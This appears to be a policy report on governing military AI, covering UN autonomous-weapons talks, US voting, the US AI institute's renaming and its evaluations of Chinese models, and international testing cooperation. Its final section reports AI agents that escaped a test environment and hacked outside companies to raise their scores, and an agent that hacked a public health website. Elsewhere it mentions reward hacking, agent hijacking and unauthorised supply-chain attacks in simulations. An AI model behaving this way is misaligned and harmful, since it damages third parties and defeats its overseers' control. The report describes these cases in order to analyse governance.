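The General Assembly excluded military AI from the work of its scientific panel and its Dialogue, so governments discuss it elsewhere. The longest-running talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Its parties first met to discuss lethal autonomous weapons in 2014 and still have no binding rules for them.

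These weapons, which critics call killer robots, select and attack targets based on sensor data rather than a person's choice. The talks mostly don't cover software that only recommends targets to an officer, so they leave out much of today's military AI. The United States and Israel have used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Iran and Gaza, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on reporting by The Guardian.

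### The weapons convention and its consensus rule

The parties add rules to the convention through protocols, and each state decides which protocols to join. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, and the United States joined that ban in 2009 with the Senate's consent.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. Supporters of a treaty have won votes by large margins in the General Assembly, which decides by majority, but have made much slower progress in Geneva, where the parties could adopt binding rules.

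Many supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, would ban unpredictable systems and those that directly target people, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026). For example, it would ban a drone that searches a town for anyone who looks like a fighter. A warship could keep a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles, perhaps with limits on where and for how long the crew may leave it in automatic mode.

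The United States has argued that existing international humanitarian law is enough to govern military AI. Whatever the weapon, an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander who sends out a drone that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer already breaks these rules, so on this view a new treaty would mainly prohibit weapons that an army could use lawfully. American officials have also argued that more precise weapons could spare civilians.

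The Defense Department has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The Biden administration wrote a voluntary code, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department presented in February 2023 and revised that November. By late November 2024, 58 states, including the United States, had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not.

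The declaration covers all military uses of AI, not just weapons. Endorsing states should review the legality of AI systems, have senior officials oversee those that could have the gravest consequences, and try to reduce unintended bias. Their armed forces should give each system a clearly defined use, test it throughout its life and train the people who operate it. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing and has no procedure for checking compliance. The February version included a promise to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the State Department left it out of the November text.

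The declaration's standing under Trump is unclear, since a government can abandon a political commitment without formally withdrawing from it. When the US delegate defended his country's record on military AI at the United Nations in November 2025, he cited the Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons and its ethical principles for AI, but not the declaration.

### How the United States voted at the United Nations

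The General Assembly first voted on autonomous weapons in 2023. The table gives vote totals from the full Assembly, except for October 2026, where it gives the vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. The 2023 and 2024 figures are from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), the 2025 figures are from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), and the October 2026 figures are from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

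| Subject and date | What the resolution provided for | For, against, abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | A UN report on states' views | 152, 4, 11 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Informal talks in New York | 166, 3, 15 | Yes |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Completing a draft in Geneva "with a view to future negotiations" | 164, 6, 7 | No (changed) |
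| Autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Negotiations on rules | 163 for, 5 against | No |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Human control of nuclear command systems | 118, 9, 44 | No (first vote on the subject) |
| Military AI in general, December 2025 | Three days of informal talks in Geneva | 167, 5, 5 | No (changed from Yes in 2024) |

The change in the US position on autonomous weapons had at least two possible causes: Trump had replaced Biden, and the resolution had become stronger. The United States had already opposed a negotiating mandate in 2024, and according to Human Rights Watch, this was a main reason that year's resolution did not include one. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution mentioned future negotiations, and Biden's diplomats might have opposed that too.

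The vote on military AI in general is better evidence of a change in policy. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The main addition in 2025 was the three days of talks, which the UN secretariat expected to cost about $78,000.

Explaining the vote on 6 November 2025, the US delegate said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). He said the resolution could lead to "a global governance regime", with centralised control over a critical technology and over American forces. He also denied that human rights law was relevant to the subject, and said the United States welcomed discussions outside the UN with other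 countries.

The United States objected mainly to where the process might lead, as with the UN's scientific panel. The Dutch delegate, who introduced the resolution with South Korea, gave this concern some support by proposing a gradual process whose endpoint states would define together. The American objection about human rights law did not require a No vote, since India shared it but abstained on the two paragraphs concerned and voted for the resolution as a whole.

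Russia also voted against the text, but for a different reason. Its delegate complained that it promoted "an exclusively Western approach" based on the idea of responsible use. The two countries' votes are therefore poor evidence of a common policy.

The General Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of the command systems through which leaders order and direct the use of nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain, France and Russia were among the nine countries that voted against the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Reaching Critical Will lists a joint explanation of vote by the United States, Britain and France.

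The United States more likely voted No because nuclear powers dislike demands from the General Assembly about their arsenals than because it wants AI to control nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France also requested votes on several other nuclear resolutions that autumn. In 2022 the three countries had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the same principle in 2024. Even so, the No vote made a widely accepted principle look more disputed than it was.

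### The summit in A Coruña

Outside the UN, governments have held three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States endorsed the non-binding documents from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the closing document, but the United States and China did not, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*.

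The number of countries endorsing the declaration later rose to 45, according to the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine. More than 60 countries had endorsed the Seoul document. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that the A Coruña declaration was the first REAIM document that neither the United States nor China supported, and doubted whether there would be a fourth summit.

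The signatories affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training. They would share information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security". Much of this repeated the United States' own declaration, which it had asked other countries to endorse three years earlier.

The US delegate had said in November that his country welcomed engagement outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN and its document creates no legal duties, so objections to the UN as a forum or to binding rules cannot explain the refusal. The United States may have objected to particular wording, as it reportedly did at the AI Action Summit in Paris, or it may have become reluctant to sign any broad multilateral text on AI. It is hard to tell which without an official American explanation, but the refusal shows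 that moving talks away from the UN is not enough to secure a US signature.

### The text of September 2026 and the review conference

The expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the International Committee of the Red Cross had called for new law, and Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. A year later, 76 states were ready, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members.

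The expert group finished its text in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes that weakened the draft, according to the same report. The final text no longer covers the design and development of weapons or refers to ethics. It covers humanitarian law rather than all international law, in line with the American view of human rights law. The group also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability (the ability to reconstruct how a system reached a decision). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns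 for a treaty, still thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

The convention's review conference, where the parties could decide on new negotiations, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting treaty negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

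On 21 November, the parties accepted a weaker mandate. They have two years to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, and the expert group may recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

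Campaigners blamed both Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. According to Antena 3, diplomats who took part said Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while American delegates had looked for a text everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, since a government may oppose a binding treaty and still want the meeting to produce a result. The American delegation also said Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that week.

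The United States let the CCW parties start work on an international instrument for a military use of AI, a year after telling the General Assembly that such a process threatened its sovereignty. The consensus rule probably explains much of the difference, because it lets the United States block the final text in the CCW, while in the General Assembly it can only vote against it.

### The arguments for and against a treaty

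Supporters of binding rules respond to the American legal argument by saying that autonomous weapons raise new problems. To judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, a commander needs some idea of what the weapon will attack, where and when. If a drone kills a family because its software misidentified a target, a court may find that nobody intended the attack or could have foreseen it.

Governments that voted for the 2024 resolution also worried about an arms race, a lower threshold for going to war, and armed groups acquiring the weapons. Humanitarian law mainly governs conduct once a war has begun, so it does little about these dangers. The ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent because the United States accepted it even though the general rule against unnecessary suffering already applied to those weapons.

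A treaty would also have to define which weapons it covers. A broad definition might include missile defences that navies have used for decades. A narrow one might leave out a swarm of drones because its operator could, in theory, stop them, even if the operator cannot follow them all. This difficulty is real, but it is less serious now that the parties have agreed on a description, which they did in September 2026. Separate rules for banned and restricted weapons would also avoid treating a ship's gun like a drone that targets people.

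Verification is the hardest problem. The same drone could attack with or without a person's approval, depending on its software, and an army could change the software after an inspection. Investigators could examine records after a suspicious attack, but only if the system kept them and the army handed them over. A traceability requirement would help, but the September text no longer has one. However, the United States still supports many rules of humanitarian law that are also hard to verify.

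Opponents of a treaty also fear that rivals would sign it and cheat, or refuse to join, while American forces obeyed. Russia's conduct in Geneva makes this a reasonable concern. China, by contrast, expressed support for a new protocol or was at least open to one, according to Antena 3, although it risks little by saying so while other states are blocking the protocol. A treaty's effect on the United States would depend on its text. A duty to keep "appropriate" human judgement would change little, because the Pentagon already has that policy, but a ban on all weapons that target people could rule out systems American commanders want.

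Supporters could also negotiate without the objectors, as states did in 2008 when they banned cluster munitions outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could have stronger rules and might make the weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the militaries most able to build them. Under the CCW's two-year mandate, those countries remain in the talks, and each can block the result.

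## The US institute and the network of institutes since 2025

The US institute kept working with its foreign counterparts, though less than before and under different instructions. It could do so while American diplomats refused summit texts because a government can test a model without signing anything. Since January 2025 the institute has been renamed twice and has lost three directors.

### From US AISI to CAISI

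The institute's staff did not go to the Paris summit in February 2025. Reuters had reported beforehand that Vance's delegation would not include them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, left the same month, and Axios then reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss recently hired employees. The plan particularly threatened the institute, which had been operating for about a year and so must have had many new employees.

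In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. This is an unconvincing description of the old institute, which could neither censor nor regulate because it tested models only with the developers' consent and its guidance was voluntary. Lutnick may have worried more about what the institute could become, since the leading companies had asked Congress to make it permanent.

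However, he kept the testing. The table compares the institute's work under Biden with the tasks NIST now lists for it. The latest change of name, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), did not change the centre's role as industry's main contact in government or its instruction on foreign regulation.

| Task | US AISI under Biden | CAISI, now CAISSI |
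|---|---|---|
| Testing | New models, by agreement with developers, for abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and for the strength of safeguards | Voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators; unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Guidance | Managing misuse of powerful models; synthetic content | Measuring and improving security; helping industry to write voluntary standards |
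| Foreign models | Not among the three functions Kelly described | Assessing adversaries' models, the adoption of foreign models and the state of international competition; looking for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Led the TRAINS task force with security, energy and health agencies | Works with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, OSTP and the intelligence agencies; still convenes TRAINS |
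| Work abroad | Chaired the Network, which sought a common understanding of AI safety risks | Guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology by foreign governments; helps ensure US dominance of international standards |

The first row changed least. The phrase "demonstrable risks" could be a way to leave out loss of human control, which governments named at Bletchley and Seoul and which is harder to demonstrate than a cyberattack. But the list of examples is open-ended, and some of the institute's work is related to loss of control. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, one team assesses "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

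The last row changed most, although the Biden administration also had commercial aims abroad. It hoped the Network would prevent a "patchwork" of rules that could hold back innovation. But the institute now has an explicit instruction to resist foreign regulation, which can conflict with its testing work. If its testers found that an American model helps novices make a dangerous virus, a European regulator could use the finding to justify a rule, giving the institute a reason to regret publishing it. This doesn't mean that anyone has suppressed a result for that reason, but foreign governments have less reason to take the institute's silence as a sign that it found no problems.

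The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 added seventeen tasks to CAISI's workload, including helping to prepare for AI failures. *AI Incident Management* (2026), a May presentation by Raunak and Cihon, quotes the plan's instruction to work with industry so that standards and response plans for cyber incidents also cover AI. CAISI also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to evaluate models during procurement. That agreement could matter because a developer that wants federal customers has a commercial reason to do well in the tests.

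### How CAISI tests Chinese models

Evaluations of Chinese models became the institute's most visible new work. CAISI published a report on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and evaluated the later DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Its fullest recent evaluation is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model the Beijing company released on 16 June 2026.

GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. CAISI did this, so it needed no agreement with Z.ai and did not send the company any of its test questions. It used the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and repeated two of the company's published tests to check that compression had not weakened the model. It accessed the American models through their developers' cloud services.

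CAISI then used item response theory to combine the results of many tests into one scale of ability. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures, so models can be placed on the same scale even if they did not all take the same tests. A gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1, or a success rate of about 91 per cent, and a model 200 points above it has a success rate of about 76 per cent.

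On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, and about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The Chinese model was therefore some six months behind in general and four months behind in cyber skills. These are some of the individual scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
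|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
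| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

The last two tests barely separate the models because all five get nearly everything right. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public software test and 36 points on the private one, which CAISI wrote. The gap may be wider on the private test because that test is harder, or because some public problems were in the training data, which would let a model reproduce answers it had seen instead of solving the problems. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 performed at a level between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on the private test CAISI measured it well below even Opus 4.6.

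GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when testers added known jailbreaks. But it never refused when they had it work on attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. It was better than other open-weight models, but worse than the closed American ones, at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI rightly warned that such results are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards.

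An obvious objection is that an office charged with American dominance should not grade America's rivals. The GLM-5.2 findings do not look rigged, however. CAISI called the model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and gave it credit for its resistance to hijacking. UK AISI, the British institute, which has no instruction to promote American technology, reached a similar conclusion in its own study. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. (The two institutes cooperate closely, so this is not a completely independent check.)

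CAISI's choice of settings is more open to criticism. For the ability tests, it switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This makes sense for measuring ability, but the public versions of those models have the filters on, so the measured gap in ability differs from the gap in what an ordinary attacker can get. For some cyber tasks, a criminal may get more use from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that sometimes does.

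Outsiders also cannot check the private tests, though publishing the tests would spoil them. A larger imbalance is that CAISI has described GLM-5.2's weaknesses in detail but has not published most of its evaluations of American models.

### The agreements of May 2026 and the June order

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI did not say in its announcement which terms had changed, but the stated purposes now include helping the government understand "the state of international AI competition".

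The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. The centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but some questions about weapons are themselves secret. To find out whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, a tester needs to know which answers are correct, and much of that knowledge is classified. The TRAINS task force brings in people from other agencies who have this knowledge. The drawback is that the public and most foreign governments will not see the results.

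Trump left this system voluntary. In June he signed an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for review but does not require tests. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the order as "slimmed-down". The institute's legal position is much the same as before, since it still cannot require developers to show it a model.

Other parts of the government can impose binding restrictions. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in the same month a brief export-control order limited access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to US citizens, and that Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day. The article connected the two events, noting that open-weight models become more attractive when Washington restricts American models.

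The episode fits badly with the administration's opposition to heavy regulation, because an order that cuts off foreign customers is far more burdensome than a safety test. It also worked against the Action Plan's aim of getting other countries to build on American technology. A government can defend such an order as an emergency measure, but the defence is stronger if the decision is based on good test results. This gives even people who dislike regulation a practical reason to support a capable institute.

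### Three directors in two years

The institute's management fell into disorder in 2026, just as its testing agreements expanded:

- In April, the administration hired a director and fired him within days.
- Chris Fall had taken over by 5 May. His resignation became public on 20 July, after about three months in the job.
- The head of NIST has since doubled as acting director.
- CAISI released its last two evaluation reports of the summer on 17 and 23 July. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped.
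- By 30 September the centre had become CAISSI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), for years the agency's main page on AI, also had its new title by then.

None of the six teams at CAISSI was hiring at the end of September.

The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research. This is true of its evaluations of particular models, but NIST has since announced the centre's key practices for handling incidents. The document carries the centre's new name, so it came out after the July reports. An institute may find it easier to publish general advice than to name a company whose model failed a test.

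British testers kept publishing their findings. On 28 September UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Such attacks tamper with software that the real targets will later install. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had done something similar in one of the institute's own tests. That autumn, Britain was the only government to have published an assessment of these American models.

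Two former officials also told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISSI is still a research unit under the director of NIST. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy.

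Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a wider move to treat model safety as a national security issue, which favours secrecy and neglects privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. He argued that such important decisions "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye".

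Others believe that the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. This view has some merit, because a small office inside a standards agency can easily discover a serious danger and fail to get anyone's attention, whereas a White House office can call in the company's chief executive the same day. The export-control order shows that the government is willing to act on particular models, and the centre would have more influence if it informed such decisions.

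The centre may well have gained influence and lost independence at the same time. No one has shown that the White House altered a finding, but there is also little public evidence that the centre's influence has grown, since it still has no permanent head and no visible increase in funds. A published evaluation that embarrassed a large American developer would be a good sign. If the centre's findings reach only the White House, outsiders won't know whether anyone acted on them.

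The centre's purpose is also in question. Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting independent firms that would check their safety practices, and in September Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if companies set up or hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government institute doesn't depend on the developer for its income and can use secret information about weapons that a private firm may not have. Companies can limit what a hired evaluator sees or end its work, though a government institute can also lose its access.

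### A small budget and no statute

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press, which would make the British budget roughly $80 million. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because CAISI can borrow experts from NIST and the security agencies, while UK AISI also pays for outside research. Even so, Britain spends several times as much as the United States on testing models, most of which are American.

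OpenAI has complained that the centre is too weak and asked policymakers to give it more money and support. This is partly self-interest, as were the companies' letters of 2024, but the complaint is still notable because the centre evaluates OpenAI.

Congress could settle the centre's position by passing a law. In 2024 committees approved two bills that would have done so, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House of Representatives, but neither became law. A statute could list the centre's tasks, give it its own budget line and require it to publish its evaluations unless they contained secrets, but it would not stop a president from choosing a poor director or dismissing a good one. The publication requirement would have mattered most after July 2026, when members of Congress had to ask why the reports had stopped, because no law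 required the centre to produce them.

### The Network without an American chair

The United States chaired the Network at its launch. In December 2025, at a meeting in San Diego hosted by CAISI, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. This dropped "safety" from the title, as the US and British institutes had already done with theirs. Britain became the Network's coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. All ten members stayed, including the United States.

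The members have published three joint testing exercises, and the American role in them shrank quickly. The US institute was one of three that ran the first, a pilot in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models keep to safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every other member except the United States as a participant. The United States may still have had a minor role, since *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of the three exercises, notes an American absence only from the third.

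That exercise, in July 2025, concerned AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Testing an agent is harder than grading a model's answers. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking exists would miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way.

Nine members of the network, all except the United States, took part in its third joint testing exercise. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led one on cyberattacks. In the first strand, the teams tested two models as agents in nine languages and had two other models judge the agents' behaviour. People then reviewed the same behaviour and could consult those judgements. The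 EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The members cared more about method than scores because nobody had settled how to test agents. They noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when no attacker was involved. Singapore and South Korea followed this up in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, and looked for five kinds of leak. One occurs when an agent does not recognise that a password is sensitive, and another when it gives internal information to outsiders.

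The study of the three exercises found no fourth one by November 2026. The Network turned from joint tests to guidance, where American influence was much stronger. In February 2026 the members published a list of points they agreed on. Under these, evaluators should state a test's purpose in advance, report how they ran it and how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages, because safeguards may work less well in some of them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* also lists the questions the members could not settle, including how much of a dangerous test an institute should share.

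In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first full guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who use existing tests with automatic grading. It is based mainly on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, and refers readers to that draft for much of the detail.

Part of the guide addresses a problem from the first joint exercise, in which the US team's carefully refined instructions raised a model's reading score by several points. The members now recommend that evaluators always grade answers the same way, but decide whether to give each model the same instructions based on the purpose of the test. To test whether particular instructions work better for a particular model, evaluators should hold the instructions and settings constant. To find the most a model can do, they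 may need different instructions for each model and should record every change. Two institutes that follow this advice may still get different scores, but each should be able to see why.

The guide leaves out attempts to break safeguards, most questions specific to agents, and studies of whether a model helps a person do something dangerous. These are the hardest parts of evaluating a frontier model, and the members said they might deal with some of them later. They plan to concentrate on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Meanwhile, Singapore, Canada and France had each written an essay on one of the open questions from February, but CAISI had not.

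US officials presented their part in the Network as a way to pursue the Action Plan. NIST promised in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests", and said the aim was to promote technical practices that encourage innovation, reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. Little of this is evident in the guide itself. For example, its advice to check an automatic grader against human judgement would be good practice in any country.

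The guide could also serve American interests by influencing how AI models are tested in the EU. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the guide refers to that requirement. If European officials rely on methods that NIST helped to write, American companies may be able to use one set of tests in both the US and the EU. US officials had wanted this influence over the EU AI Office since 2024. That influence depends on the quality of American technical work, so cutting the institute's staff or budget would weaken it.

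### Working with Britain

The closest cooperation among the ten institutes was between the British and American ones. By September 2025 both were helping Anthropic and OpenAI find and fix weaknesses in their systems, according to UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Microsoft announced partnerships with both institutes on the same day in May 2026.

In July 2026 the US and UK institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July, after which nobody would be able to recall it. The institutes published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

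They used two tests. The first was ExploitBench, in which a model gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser and has to build an attack on it. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4 per cent in an assessment released six days earlier, which shows how much scores can vary even on the same test. The most serious successful attacks let an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 achieved this in none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in about 20.

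The second was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack.

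The institutes called these results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. But they produced a common finding within a week, just after CAISI lost its director and five months after the United States told the UN that AI governance was not its business. Neither government had to accept an obligation or agree on the word "safety" to do this. Cooperation was also easier because both governments were worried about a Chinese model with strong cyber skills and could criticize it without political trouble at home.

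The arrangement's weak point is that it depends on a few people on each side having the time and permission to continue. After the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI listed no further joint evaluation with the American institute through late October, though it kept testing American models by itself.

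## Calls for an international agreement and the White House response, July to December 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In September, Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had hacked the website of Medicare, their public health insurance scheme, in June. The damage was small, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic began to say publicly that AI development might have to slow down.

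### Who asked for what

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It was about automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The signatories asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of this work (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that the world currently "lacks" such tools (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

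The letter's signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later if they had to. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out that the letter does not ask for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and endorsed the request, but would have gone somewhat further.

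Anthropic's chief executive did go further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the July attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

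1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

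Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help partly because some forms of coordination are, in Amodei's words, "legally challenging". US competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. The third step is vague about what governments would agree on. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* restated that step as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

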